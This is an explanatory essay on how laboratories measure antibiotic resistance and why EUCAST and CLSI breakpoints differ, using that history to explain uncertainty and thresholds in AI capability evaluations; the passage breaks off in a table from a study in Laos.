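# Antimicrobial resistance surveillance and what it teaches about comparing AI measurements

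## What is measured when a bacterium is called resistant, or an AI model capable?

Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is the ability of a microbe to survive a drug that would normally stop it. The same laboratory work tells doctors about resistance in a single patient and health ministries how common it is and whether it is growing. A hospital laboratory grows a bacterium from a patient's sample, exposes it to a set of antibiotics and reports which of them are likely to work. Surveillance networks gather these reports and publish the share that show resistance. The thousands of contributing laboratories do not all use the same test or the same rules for interpreting the results.

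Companies and governments now measure AI models in a similar way. They give a model a set of tasks, score it, and decide whether it is capable enough to call for extra precautions. Here too, many testers use different methods, and people still want to compare their results. Microbiologists have worked on this problem for decades, so their experience is a natural precedent, but it is useful only to someone who knows what their numbers measure.

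Two organisations write most of the rules for antibiotic testing. The European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing (EUCAST) brings together a European medical society, the EU's disease control agency and the national committees. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), based in the United States, writes rules used there and in many other countries.

### From blood culture to report

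A patient arrives at a hospital with a high fever and a suspected bloodstream infection. A nurse draws blood into bottles of nutrient broth, and the laboratory keeps the bottles warm. If bacteria grow, a technician spreads a drop of the broth over an agar plate, and by the next morning separate colonies have appeared. A strain grown in pure culture from one patient's sample is called an isolate. The laboratory then identifies the species, often with a mass spectrometer. Suppose it is *Escherichia coli* and the doctor wants to use ciprofloxacin, a common fluoroquinolone antibiotic.

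The susceptibility test requires a known quantity of bacteria. EUCAST (2023) tells laboratories to pick well-isolated colonies from overnight growth and suspend them in liquid until it is as cloudy as the 0.5 McFarland standard. For *E. coli*, that means roughly 100 to 200 million living cells per millilitre.

The most exact of the usual tests is broth microdilution. A technician fills a row of small wells with broth, doubling the drug concentration from each well to the next, as in 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 mg/L. By international convention the series runs up and down from 1 mg/L, so the same values recur throughout the field. Every well gets the same dose of bacteria. EUCAST's *Breakpoint tables for interpretation of MICs and zone diameters* (2026) give the conditions for *E. coli* and its relatives: 500,000 cells per millilitre in the well, a sealed panel, and incubation in ordinary air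 at 35 ± 1°C for 18 ± 2 hours. The lowest concentration that completely stops visible growth is the minimum inhibitory concentration, or MIC. If the well with 0.125 mg/L is cloudy and the well with 0.25 mg/L is clear, the MIC is 0.25 mg/L. The concentration that would just have stopped this strain lies somewhere between the two, and the test cannot locate it more precisely.

Disk diffusion is a cheaper way to get the same answer. The technician spreads the suspension over an agar plate and lays small paper disks on it, each loaded with a fixed amount of one drug. The drug spreads outward, becoming less concentrated with distance, and the bacteria grow only where the concentration is too low to stop them. The edge of the clear zone around the disk corresponds to the MIC (Matuschek and Åhman, 2022, *Basic methodology for disk diffusion and broth microdilution*), so a wider zone means a lower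 MIC. But the zone's diameter can't be interpreted until someone has calibrated it against MICs for the same drug and species. For the antibiotic cefotaxime, EUCAST pairs an MIC of 1 mg/L or less with a zone of at least 20 mm around a 5 µg disk, and an MIC above 2 mg/L with a zone under 17 mm.

A test result usually reaches the ward as a single letter, S, I or R. Under EUCAST's definitions, S (susceptible) means that treatment is highly likely to succeed at the standard dose, and R (resistant) means that it is highly likely to fail even when the patient's exposure to the drug is increased. I is the category between them, and EUCAST and CLSI define it differently. The numbers that separate the categories are called clinical breakpoints. Testing takes time, which matters when a patient has a bloodstream infection. EUCAST has a rapid disk test that starts directly from the positive blood bottle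 and gives a result in four to six hours. EUCAST complains that laboratories wait another 18 hours only because the quicker test would disturb their routine.

### Why the recipe is fixed

An MIC is better thought of as the result of a particular test than as a property of the bacterium, comparable to a melting point. The result depends on how many bacteria are exposed to the drug, in what broth, and for how long.

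The growth medium, for example, can affect the result. EUCAST (2026) notes that the original specification for Mueller-Hinton agar, the standard medium, did not set levels for calcium and magnesium ions, which alter the activity of several drugs, most of all the aminoglycosides. It also did not set a level for thymidine, which interferes with trimethoprim. Two careful laboratories could therefore buy the same product by name and get different results. The agar should also be 4 mm deep, and NordicAST (2025), the Nordic committee for these tests, shows that a thinner layer produces larger zones, which would make a strain look more susceptible than it is. EUCAST also notes that systematically shortening incubation from 20 hours to 16 noticeably widens the spread of results, and that larger changes in incubation time shift the MIC itself.

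To make MICs comparable, the International Organization for Standardization publishes a reference method for broth microdilution, ISO 20776-1, that fixes the medium, the inoculum and the incubation. The method does not imitate the human body, and an MIC measured at 35°C in Mueller-Hinton broth is no "truer" than one measured under other conditions. Some species, such as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia, grow badly in the plain broth. EUCAST keeps the procedure for them but adds lysed horse blood and a growth factor.

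For daily testing, most hospital laboratories replace the reference method with disks, gradient strips or automated machines, which their makers have to calibrate against it. In EUCAST's *MIC and Zone diameter distributions*, a public database with more than 30,000 sets of results, results from accepted methods rarely differ by more than one doubling step. A breakpoint is valid only for the test method it was set for. At the American Society for Microbiology's question session, *January 2026 AAR Insights and Discussion* (2026), Simner, speaking for CLSI, warned laboratories that if they borrow a breakpoint from the other organisation, they should also use its test method.

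### How far to trust one MIC

MIC readings vary even when the test method is fixed. EUCAST advises that, at best, an MIC of 1.0 mg/L represents a value between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L. When an expert tests the same isolate repeatedly with the same materials, EUCAST estimates that 97 to 99% of readings fall within one doubling step of the mean. A different batch of broth or a different operator widens the spread.

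Mouton, Meletiadis and colleagues (2018), in *Variation of MIC measurements*, tested how much MIC readings vary across laboratories. They sent 25 strains of *Staphylococcus aureus* to five laboratories, four times each, without saying which samples were duplicates. The laboratories measured the MIC of the drug linezolid with gradient strips, and 22 strains gave usable results, for a total of 440 readings. Total variation was about 1.3 doubling steps at the 95% level and two steps at the 99% level.

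The sources do not quite agree on how much of that variation reflects real differences between strains. EUCAST quotes published estimates that technical variation makes up about 70% of the spread among bacteria without acquired resistance, and argues that the rest is too small and unpredictable to be useful. Mouton and colleagues attributed 48% of the variation to strains in their full analysis and 26% in a subset, but concluded that even four repeats per laboratory were not enough to measure strain differences reliably. Those percentages come from one drug and one species, so they should not be generalized far. In practice, both sources imply that a single MIC can show whether an isolate probably belongs with the normal members of its species, but cannot rank two normal isolates against each other.

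For the patient with *E. coli* in the blood, the classification now depends on where the MIC lies. EUCAST's *Ciprofloxacin* (2021), which gives the reasons for the current breakpoints, classifies *E. coli* as S at 0.25 mg/L or below and as R above 0.5. An isolate whose typical reading is 0.016 is four doublings below the S breakpoint, so ordinary error will not change its classification. An isolate whose typical reading is 0.5 may read 0.25 (S) on Monday, 0.5 (I) on Tuesday and 1 (R) on Wednesday without anyone having made a mistake.

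EUCAST acknowledges this by marking 0.5 mg/L as an "area of technical uncertainty" for ciprofloxacin. The mark is a warning to the laboratory and does not add a fourth category. The technician may repeat the test, try another method, attach a comment, downgrade the result to a more cautious category, or leave the drug off the report if there are good alternatives. These options are sensible for a patient, but they mean that two competent laboratories can report the same borderline isolate differently, or that one can give no result for the drug.

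### Two lines on one distribution

Microbiologists draw two different lines across the MIC scale, and a good deal of confusion about resistance figures comes from mixing them up.

The epidemiological cut-off value (ECOFF), which CLSI calls an ECV, is the highest MIC found among "wild-type" members of a species, meaning those with no acquired resistance detectable in a growth test. It doesn't take into account any information about patients or doses. EUCAST wants at least five separate collections of MICs before it sets a full ECOFF. The clinical breakpoint, by contrast, separates infections that the drug will probably cure at a stated dose from those it probably will not.

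EUCAST (2007) published the ciprofloxacin MICs of 9,123 *E. coli* isolates, pooled from many sources, and put the ECOFF at 0.03 mg/L. The table compares these isolates with that ECOFF and the 2021 clinical breakpoints.

| MIC (mg/L) | Isolates | By the ECOFF | By the clinical breakpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 or less | 203 | wild type | S |
| 0.008 | 2,746 | wild type | S |
| 0.016 | 3,793 | wild type | S |
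| 0.03 | 574 | wild type | S |
| 0.06 | 377 | non-wild type | S |
| 0.125 | 428 | non-wild type | S |
| 0.25 | 328 | non-wild type | S |
| 0.5 | 109 | non-wild type | I |
| 1 | 65 | non-wild type | R |
| 2 or more | 500 | non-wild type | R |

The ECOFF classifies 1,807 of these isolates (20%) as having acquired some resistance, while the clinical breakpoints classify 565 (6%) as resistant. EUCAST warns that such pooled collections cannot be used to infer resistance rates anywhere, since some contributors deliberately sent in many resistant strains. But both counts cover the same isolates, so the more than threefold difference between them comes entirely from the choice of cutoff.

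The 1,133 isolates at 0.06, 0.125 and 0.25 mg/L account for most of the gap. Resistance to this class of drugs tends to build up one mutation at a time, and many of these strains probably have the first. The standard dose should still work against them, but a public health officer may want to count them because EUCAST notes that further resistance is more likely where susceptibility has already fallen. The ECOFF also has borderline cases, since some of the 377 isolates at 0.06 mg/L may be normal strains that happened to measure one dilution step too high.

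The left-hand side of the distribution shows why the position of a breakpoint matters. EUCAST's *Implications of breakpoints splitting the wild type and/or resistant populations* (2016) explains that a wild type normally spreads over three to five doubling steps, mostly because of technical variation. A breakpoint between 0.008 and 0.016 mg/L would put 2,949 wild-type isolates on one side and 4,367 on the other, and many of them would change sides if the test were repeated. EUCAST avoids such breakpoints whenever it can. It would also like to avoid splitting the resistant bacteria, but with ciprofloxacin these range from just above the wild type to 256 mg/L, so any clinical breakpoint has to fall among them.

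So where does 0.25 come from? Pharmacologists measure exposure as the area under the curve of drug concentration in the blood over 24 hours, count only the part of the drug that blood proteins do not bind, and divide by the MIC. For *E. coli* and its relatives EUCAST uses a target ratio of 72. Two infusions of 400 mg a day give an area of 21 to 29 mg·h/L, of which 70 to 80% is unbound, so roughly 15 to 23. Dividing by 72 gives the highest MIC at which the target still holds:

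15 / 72 ≈ 0.2 mg/L and 23 / 72 ≈ 0.3 mg/L

The breakpoint of 0.25 lies between them. The higher oral dose, 750 mg twice a day, raises the limit to about 0.4. This calculation is rough; EUCAST drew on computer simulations in which drug levels varied from patient to patient.

EUCAST also cites evidence from patients. Forrest and colleagues in 1993 followed acutely ill people treated with ciprofloxacin, mainly for pneumonia caught in hospital. Treatment succeeded clinically in 80% of the 45 patients whose ratio of total drug exposure to MIC exceeded 125, and in 42% of the 19 patients at or below that ratio. The difference is large, but the groups are small and come from one kind of severe illness. Still, Forrest's team also proposed a breakpoint of 0.25 mg/L based on these data.

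The clinical breakpoint depends on doses and outcomes, so it can change when these change or when people learn more about them. The ECOFF should stay the same, as *The European Union Summary Report on Antimicrobial Resistance* points out in its definitions. In 2007, EUCAST's S breakpoint for ciprofloxacin in *E. coli* was 0.5 mg/L. EUCAST revised the ciprofloxacin breakpoints in 2016, and the 109 isolates at 0.5 mg/L in the table, all S by the old breakpoint, are no longer S, although the bacteria had not changed.

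The clinical breakpoint and the ECOFF sometimes coincide. Patients with invasive *Salmonella* infections did badly on ciprofloxacin even when the bacteria had only slightly raised MICs, so EUCAST set the clinical breakpoint at the ECOFF, 0.06 mg/L. A drug can also work poorly against wild-type bacteria, which have no acquired resistance. Most wild-type strains of *S. pneumoniae* have ciprofloxacin MICs around 1 mg/L, and EUCAST gives no clinical breakpoint because it considers the drug a poor choice against them. "Resistant" can therefore mean either that a bacterium has acquired resistance or that the drug will fail, and anyone publishing a surveillance figure needs to state which meaning it uses.

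### The same steps for an AI model

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do on a defined set of tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, written by a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, starts with the question of what the test is supposed to measure. For microbiologists, the definition of the MIC already settles that question. For an AI evaluation, the answer may be something like "mathematical reasoning", which nobody can observe directly. The evaluator therefore picks tasks to stand for it, such as multiple-choice questions with fixed answers or open-ended problems that a person or a second AI model grades against a written scheme. The score is often just the share of tasks the model gets right. An MIC at least has a physical unit, milligrams per litre, whereas a score of 60%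 means only that the model got 60% of those particular tasks right.

AI results also depend on test conditions, including elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget or further training used to bring out a model's best performance. Results can shift with the wording of the prompt, the amount of reasoning the evaluator allows, the number of attempts that count, whether the developer's safeguards are on, and even which company's servers run the model. Laboratories keep broth and incubation time constant, but the Network does not want evaluators to fix every AI test condition. It asks them to grade all models' answers in the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. Horse blood is used for *S. pneumoniae* for the same reason, but EUCAST has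 written down which species get it, whereas AI evaluators work out the equivalent for each model by trial and error. The Network asks evaluators to record every change and to take the final score from tasks they did not use while adjusting the settings, because settings adjusted on the scored tasks may raise the score without revealing more of the model's ability.

Scores also vary when a test is repeated. The same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, even with its deliberate randomness set to zero, because of how the provider's computers batch requests. The Network recommends running several trials per task and publishing a margin of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. That margin covers only chance variation within one set-up, not the difference a better prompt or a larger budget would have made. Similarly, the one-step error of an MIC applies only if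 everyone used the right broth.

The last step in measuring an AI model's capability is to compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. Like a breakpoint in resistance testing, the threshold turns a continuous measurement into a category that triggers action. A doctor who sees an R chooses another drug, and a developer whose model is found to have crossed the threshold must add protections. In both cases the person who acts may see only the category. An *E. coli* isolate measured at 0.5 mg/L could have been put in a different category if the laboratory had tested it a day later. Retesting could also change the category of a model whose confidence interval straddles the threshold.

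## Why do EUCAST and CLSI draw the line in different places?

### Europe's seven rulebooks

EUCAST took on its present job because European countries used different breakpoints. According to EUCAST's *Harmonisation of breakpoints for existing antimicrobial agents* (2025), at least seven sets of clinical breakpoints have been in use in Europe. In 2002 the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Norway and Sweden each had an active breakpoint committee. Many other European countries had no national system and said they followed CLSI. The same isolate could be classified differently in different countries, which confused doctors and made comparisons of national resistance rates misleading.

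The European Society of Clinical Microbiology and Infectious Diseases (ESCMID) founded EUCAST in 1997, but its present form dates from 2002, when Gunnar Kahlmeter of Sweden became chair after restructuring it. Each of the six national committees had a seat on the new Steering Committee, and EUCAST (2025) also lists delegates from the Czech Republic and Greece for that first year. For each drug, the national committees submitted their recommended doses, the infections they used it for, their MIC data and their existing breakpoints. If most countries gave the same dose, the Steering Committee took that as the standard. It then looked for a breakpoint that everyone could accept, sent its proposal to the national committees, revised it and opened it to wider comment.

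By 2010 Europe had shared breakpoints for all commonly used drugs. If a national committee disagrees with one of them, EUCAST publishes the objection alongside the agreed value. A country can ask for an exception for a particular drug but not an exemption from the general rules, although it is free to leave EUCAST. All of Europe now uses EUCAST's guidance, as do many countries elsewhere, according to ESCMID's *EUCAST*.

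### Two kinds of committee

CLSI, the older body, began in 1968 as the National Committee for Clinical Laboratory Standards and published its first document on susceptibility testing in 1975. More than 50 countries use its standards. Weinstein and Lewis (2020), in *The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute Subcommittee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing*, describe how it works and compare it with EUCAST from CLSI's perspective. EUCAST (2025) sets out its own procedures.

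| | EUCAST Steering Committee | CLSI susceptibility subcommittee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Officers appointed by ESCMID, a delegate from each national breakpoint committee, two delegates from other member countries | Volunteer microbiologists, infectious disease physicians and pharmacists, from any country |
| Decisions | By agreement, so any member can veto | By open vote |
| Meetings | Five a year, with a few visiting delegates and observers | Two a year, open to the public, usually 150 to 200 people |
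| Drug companies | May present data to the committee | Join the discussion, but employees of firms that depend mainly on drug sales cannot vote |
| Outside comment | 6 to 12 weeks of consultation on major decisions, with comments and replies online | Comments at meetings and on drafts, and a right of appeal |

EUCAST and CLSI are also funded differently. Contracts with the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease control agency, pay for part of EUCAST's work, and all its documents are free. China holds one of the two seats for other member countries until 2027, but EUCAST's funding does not cover members from outside Europe. CLSI is a not-for-profit organisation that sells many of its standards, but its breakpoint tables are free to read online, and it now offers poorer countries discounts on other products.

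Weinstein and Lewis object that EUCAST decides behind closed doors, has no appeals process and gives CLSI no seat, although EUCAST's chair advises CLSI's subcommittee. EUCAST closes parts of its meetings because companies show it confidential data on drugs that are not yet on the market. CLSI's openness also has a drawback, since the manufacturer usually proposes the breakpoint for a new drug and its staff can then join the debate. It is not obvious which arrangement leaves more room for commercial influence. The procedures differ more than the results do. Weinstein and Lewis report that when the two bodies disagree about where S ends, the gap is usually one doubling step, which is within the error of an MIC test.

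### The regulators behind them

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not CLSI, has the legal power to set breakpoints. Humphries and Simner (2025) describe the resulting problems in *Major updates to FDA-recognized Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute breakpoints*. In 2006 the FDA began requiring the testing devices it clears for sale to use FDA-recognised breakpoints. This mattered little while the FDA and CLSI mostly agreed, but in 2010 CLSI started making major revisions, partly because studies had shown treatment failing in patients whose isolates the laboratory had reported as susceptible.

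The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gave the FDA a way to adopt CLSI's breakpoints, with a review every six months. The FDA's list and CLSI's still differed in more than 100 places in 2024. The FDA had rejected some breakpoints because CLSI assumed doses outside the drug's approved use, and others because there were no clinical data for the species. The disagreement also meant that new breakpoints took longer to reach hospital laboratories. In January 2025 the FDA recognised whole CLSI standards at once, so its website now lists only the exceptions and additions.

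EUCAST has an easier relationship with the European Medicines Agency (EMA). It works out the breakpoints for a new drug while the EMA reviews the company's application, and publishes them if the agency approves the drug. EMA staff may observe Steering Committee meetings. At the January 2026 question session of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), Kahlmeter said that CLSI has to heed the FDA's processes, whereas EUCAST must cooperate with the EMA but is not legally required to "heed" it. A new breakpoint therefore needs the agreement of both CLSI and the FDA in the United States, but only of EUCAST in Europe.

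### How a committee arrives at a number

EUCAST and CLSI both use the same three kinds of evidence, which are MIC distributions, the drug's behaviour in the body, and the outcomes of treated patients. The ciprofloxacin breakpoint is an example of how these fit together, but the general procedure requires judgement at more points than one example can show.

EUCAST first collects complete MIC distributions for each species the drug is meant to treat. It rejects published summaries that give only a median or a percentage resistant, because they don't show the shape of the wild-type distribution. Next it settles the dose. The standard dose normally determines where S ends, and the higher dose, if there is one, determines where R begins.

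The committee then needs to know how much exposure to the drug is needed for treatment to work. For some drugs, such as ciprofloxacin, the best guide is total exposure divided by the MIC, and for others it is the share of the day that the concentration of unbound drug stays above the MIC. The estimates come from experiments in vitro, in animals and, less often, in people. Much of the animal evidence comes from infected mice, and EUCAST warns that these results may not apply to every type of human infection.

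The committee runs a Monte Carlo simulation to allow for differences between patients. The simulation generates a large number of imaginary patients who absorb and clear the drug at different speeds, and counts how many reach the target at each MIC. Suppose 99% reach it at an MIC of 0.5 mg/L, 93% at 1 mg/L and 70% at 2 mg/L. A committee that wants 95% of patients to reach the target will set its breakpoint at 0.5 mg/L, while one that accepts 90% will set it at 1 mg/L. The breakpoints differ by a factor of two even though neither committee has made a mistake.

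EUCAST lists several other choices of this kind. The target may be to stop bacterial growth, to kill 90% of the bacteria, or to kill 99.9%. The imaginary patients may resemble healthy volunteers or people in intensive care, whose drug levels vary far more. The calculation may use drug levels in blood or in the fluid lining the lungs. EUCAST says the answer can vary by several doubling steps depending on these choices.

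Clinical outcomes should decide where to draw the line, but older drugs may lack systematic outcome data, or doctors may have given them mostly in combination with other drugs. So the committee has to weigh three imperfect cut-offs. *En Route towards European Clinical Breakpoints for Veterinary Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing*, a position paper on the approach of EUCAST's veterinary committee, says there is no generally accepted formula for combining them.

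### Where two competent committees part

Weinstein and Lewis think that differences in dose, usually the first explanation people give, rarely account for the different breakpoints, because companies often use the same clinical trials to win approval from the FDA and the EMA. They expect dose to matter more for old drugs and in parts of the world where doctors prescribe differently. EUCAST publishes the doses behind its breakpoints and warns that the breakpoints may not be valid in a country whose practice is very different.

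EUCAST's refusal to split the wild type has a clearer effect, as in the case of cefuroxime, a cephalosporin antibiotic. Calculations of drug exposure put the S breakpoint at 4 mg/L for a dose of 0.75 g three times a day. But 4 mg/L falls in the middle of the wild type of *E. coli*, which also meant that many patients on that dose would get marginal or inadequate treatment. EUCAST raised the breakpoint to 8 mg/L and, to compensate, tied it to a dose of 1.5 g three times a day. The laboratory's need for a repeatable result thus changed the dose on which an S result is based. A committee that put the usual dose first could have kept the lower breakpoint or decided that the drug was a poor choice.

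EUCAST sometimes sets no breakpoint for a species. Its breakpoint of 64 mg/L for nitrofurantoin, a drug for bladder infections, suits *Enterococcus faecalis*, whose wild type ends at 32. But the wild type of the related *Enterococcus faecium* runs up to 256, so a breakpoint of 64 would split it, and there was no good evidence that the drug worked against that species. EUCAST therefore gives no breakpoint for it. CLSI also prefers not to split the wild type, as its reasoning about colistin shows, so the two bodies probably differ less in principle here than in how firmly they apply it.

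They also differ over how much evidence a breakpoint needs. CLSI revised its breakpoints for daptomycin against enterococci after new data on drug exposure and patient outcomes. EUCAST declined to set any, and its table lists the combination as having "insufficient evidence". It found that even the highest published dose, 12 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, does not give enough exposure to cover every wild-type strain, and that the dose needed for bloodstream infection is far above what the EMA has licensed. A doctor with a seriously ill patient may prefer an uncertain breakpoint to none, but an S result based on an uncertain breakpoint can also give false confidence.

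### Two meanings of I

Readers probably misunderstand the letter I more than any of the numbers. Since 2019 EUCAST has defined it as "susceptible, increased exposure", which means that treatment is highly likely to work if the patient gets more of the drug or if the drug concentrates where the infection is.

CLSI still calls the category "intermediate", and it can mean several things. A higher dose may work, the drug may concentrate at the site of infection, or the MIC may be too close to a breakpoint for anyone to be sure of the category. Weinstein and Lewis defend this last use. They argue that MIC readings vary, so without a buffer some susceptible isolates would be reported as resistant, which could rule out a life-saving drug. EUCAST handles the same problem with areas of technical uncertainty, which are warnings for the laboratory rather than the doctor. Doctors get a clearer report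 under EUCAST, but only if the laboratory has dealt with the uncertainty before sending it.

CLSI has a separate category for some drugs, "susceptible dose-dependent", which in practice means much the same to a doctor as EUCAST's I. EUCAST considers it a poor name because every breakpoint depends on the dose.

EUCAST and CLSI can give the same isolate different letters even when the treatment is similar, as they do for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections. Its wild type is naturally less sensitive to many drugs than that of *E. coli*, so patients often need high doses. For those drugs, EUCAST can set the S breakpoint at 0.001 mg/L, an artificial value that leaves no isolates in the S category. EUCAST then classes every wild-type isolate as I to remind the doctor to give the higher dose. Kahlmeter told the ASM session that for *Pseudomonas* a EUCAST I equals a CLSI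 S, with a reminder about exposure. Anyone who adds I to R when counting resistance will therefore get very different totals from the two systems.

Some differences of this kind concern whether the drug works, not just how results are labelled. One user told EUCAST that their laboratory used to report *Haemophilus influenzae*, which causes ear and chest infections, as susceptible to oral cefuroxime under CLSI's rules. After switching to EUCAST's rules, the laboratory always had to report it as I, although local doctors were happy with the drug. EUCAST answered that it had found no clinical evidence to support this use. Many upper respiratory infections clear up without treatment, so the doctors' satisfaction does not show that the drug works. That is a fair point, but these recoveries also make it hard to show that the drug fails.

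People have needed time to get used to the new definition of the I category. A participant in the ASM session asked how a laboratory in Pakistan could persuade doctors that I no longer meant a buffer for laboratory error. Kahlmeter replied that it takes trust between laboratories and doctors. He said several European countries had at first declared the problem unsolvable, but everyone accepted the change within a year or two.

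### Colistin

Colistin is an old antibiotic that damages the kidneys. Doctors largely gave it up when safer drugs arrived, and returned to it in the mid-2000s because some bacteria had become resistant to nearly everything else. EUCAST and CLSI have looked at much the same evidence on colistin but report it differently.

Humphries explains CLSI's reasoning in ASM's *Colistin Breakpoints Redux* (2020). Most of the relevant bacteria have MICs of 2 mg/L or less, and colistin should work against them if its average concentration in the blood is about 2 mg/L. A lower breakpoint would split the wild type, while a higher one would require doses too toxic to the kidneys. Up to 65% of patients whose lowest blood level between doses exceeds 2.2 mg/L suffer acute kidney injury. On these grounds alone, 2 mg/L seems the obvious breakpoint between S and R.

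But fewer than half of patients with normal kidneys reach 2 mg/L, because doctors inject an inactive form of the drug, which the body clears faster than it converts to the active form. Levels in the lungs are much lower. In trials of newer drugs, 24 to 56% of patients on treatments that included colistin died within 30 days, compared with 10 to 17% of those on the alternative. These ranges come from several trials with different kinds of patients, so they do not give a single measure of how much worse colistin is. They are still hard to reconcile with CLSI's definition of susceptible, which implies a high probability of success. In 2020 CLSI therefore gave colistin no S category. An MIC of 2 mg/L or less is I, and anything higher is R.

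Colistin is a poor drug, but CLSI kept a breakpoint for it, partly for regulatory reasons. Without a breakpoint that the FDA recognises, no company can get a colistin test cleared for sale in the United States, and laboratories would find it harder to detect resistance. CLSI also wanted to attach a warning about the risks. Simner added at the ASM session that a doctor who sees an I result should first look for another drug that the laboratory has reported as S.

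EUCAST cannot use I in this way because it defines I to mean that a higher dose should work, and with colistin there is no higher dose to give. EUCAST's dosage table lists 4.5 million units twice a day after a loading dose of 9 million, and "None" under high dosage. So EUCAST had only S and R, divided at 2 mg/L.

That left laboratories reporting S for colistin, a drug with a bad record. Following EUCAST's *Breakpoint Committee consultation on Colistin* (2021), the 2022 tables put the colistin breakpoints in brackets, which mean that the number comes from the ECOFF. A laboratory can still report R but should avoid reporting S or I. If it must report either, it should add a comment that the patient needs an additional measure, such as a second active drug.

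The committees' colistin values are closer than their category letters suggest. *Appropriate use of colistin in neonates, infants and children* compares the values from 2022. For *E. coli* and its relatives, and for *Acinetobacter*, another hospital pathogen, both committees set the start of resistance just above 2 mg/L, and neither promises that the drug will work below that line. The values differ only for *P. aeruginosa*, for which EUCAST uses 4 mg/L because the wild type extends that far. CLSI classes an isolate at exactly 4 mg/L as R, while EUCAST counts it as wild type.

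The FDA took longer to persuade. CLSI submitted its reasons in May 2020, and in January 2023 the FDA declined to recognise the breakpoints. It later reversed that decision, still holding that the data are limited but accepting that knowing the MIC may help doctors treating a life-threatening infection. The FDA calls this use of I and R "unconventional", since R here essentially marks the end of the wild type. The American system had therefore also adopted an ECOFF as a clinical breakpoint, though it didn't quite say so.

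### What aligns easily and what does not

Someone at the ASM session asked which decision had divided the two organisations most. Kahlmeter did not name one. He said they agree most easily on technical questions, such as the amount of drug in a disk, the growth medium and the incubation conditions, and that policy and strategy are sometimes harder. Patel, speaking for CLSI, added that the two sides are usually discussing a difference before it becomes official.

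Good evidence supports the first half of Kahlmeter's answer. Both organisations base their MICs on the same ISO method, and they now work together on quality control ranges, the results a laboratory should get when it tests a known strain. But even technical agreement can be expensive for drugs already in use. Weinstein and Lewis describe how CLSI tested the EUCAST disks that contain a different amount of drug from its own. The choice of disk made no significant difference to the categories, but CLSI decided not to switch because the studies needed to validate the new disks would have cost a great deal and done little for patients. Instead, the two bodies set up a joint working group to agree on disk contents in future.

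Several older disks therefore still differ, which is one reason Simner warns that laboratories borrowing a breakpoint should also use the test method it was set for. Laboratories that follow EUCAST may turn to CLSI for *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, a hospital bacterium that resists many drugs, because CLSI has more breakpoints for it. CLSI laboratories may use EUCAST's zone diameters for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole against certain streptococci. If they use a disk with a different drug content, the zone changes size and the borrowed breakpoint is not valid. A similar mismatch can occur with colistin. *Evaluation of Agar Dilution Method in Susceptibility Testing of Polymyxins* notes that EUCAST accepts only broth microdilution for it, while CLSI also allows two other methods for some species.

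The disagreement over *S. maltophilia* is about policy. EUCAST reviewed the literature and found very little evidence to support a clinical breakpoint for any drug against it, whereas CLSI still offers several. But policies can converge when both sides go back to the evidence. EUCAST never set a doxycycline breakpoint for *Acinetobacter* because, although the drug looked promising in the laboratory, it did not find the clinical data convincing. CLSI removed its own breakpoint after a recent review.

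### One world standard or two?

Weinstein and Lewis give practical reasons for a single standard. It would reduce confusion for doctors and laboratories, make it cheaper for manufacturers to add new drugs and breakpoints to their machines, and simplify global surveillance, which relies on routine hospital results. Europe's experience suggests this is possible, since six committees with their own histories and national habits gave up their separate rules in eight years. EARS-Net, the European surveillance network, now accepts only results interpreted by EUCAST's rules.

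The main argument against a single world breakpoint is the work involved. Someone would have to reassess decades of old drugs, often to remove a difference of one doubling step that the test can barely detect. The law is also an obstacle, because Europe's national committees could bind themselves to a common decision but CLSI cannot bind the FDA. The FDA might reject a world breakpoint, as it first rejected the one for colistin. Dosing also differs between regions, so a single breakpoint would suit some regions badly.

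Having two committees also helps because each covers bacteria and drugs that the other does not. When they disagree, as they do over daptomycin, doctors can see that the evidence is weak, which a single table might have hidden. This benefit is easy to exaggerate, because most laboratories follow one rulebook and never see the other committee's doubts. The case for agreeing on what "I" means looks much stronger than the weak case for reopening every old breakpoint, because one doctor may now read "I" as a reason to raise the dose and another as a reason to look for a different drug.

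Surveillance may not have to wait for either, because it can use ECOFFs instead of clinical breakpoints. Kahlmeter told the ASM session that much of Europe's monitoring of animals and food does this, which avoids the differences between countries and between years. A ministry that counted resistance this way could compare its figures fairly with its neighbours', but would still need clinical breakpoints to tell its doctors how often a drug is likely to fail.

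## How much of a reported resistance rate comes from the rulebook and the laboratory?

### One year's isolates under two rulebooks

Mahosot Hospital in Vientiane has one of the few laboratories in Laos that can supply resistance data. In 2017 the laboratory tested bacteria with disks and classified them by CLSI's rules, but its research network was considering a move to EUCAST. Cusack, Ashley and colleagues (2019) examined how the move would change the results in *Impact of CLSI and EUCAST breakpoint discrepancies on reporting of antimicrobial susceptibility*. They took the zone diameters recorded in 2017 for the first isolate from each patient and classified each isolate twice, once by CLSI's 2018 table and once by EUCAST's. They did not retest any bacteria or remeasure any zones, so every difference comes from the tables.

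The comparison covered *E. coli*, *P. aeruginosa* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a relative of *E. coli* that often causes infections in hospital. One of the drugs, amoxicillin-clavulanic acid, combines a penicillin with a compound that blocks one of the bacteria's defences. Meropenem is a carbapenem, a class of drugs that doctors try to reserve for infections that resist others.

| Species (isolates) | Drug | Resistant by CLSI 2018 | Resistant by EUCAST 2018 | Same category in both |
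|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* (428) | Ciprofloxacin | 46.5% | 59.1% | 77.8% |
| *E. coli* | Amoxicillin-clavulanic acid | 19.9% | 52.3% | 64.7% |
| *E. coli* | Ceftriaxone | 57.9% | 58.2% | 98.4% |
| *K. pneumoniae* (208) | Ciprofloxacin | 13.9% | 37.5% | 61.5% |
| *K. pneumoniae* | Amoxicillin-clavulanic acid | 22.1% | 35.6% | 85.6% |
| *P. aeruginosa* (78) | Ciprofloxacin | 10.3% | 28.2% | 82.1% |
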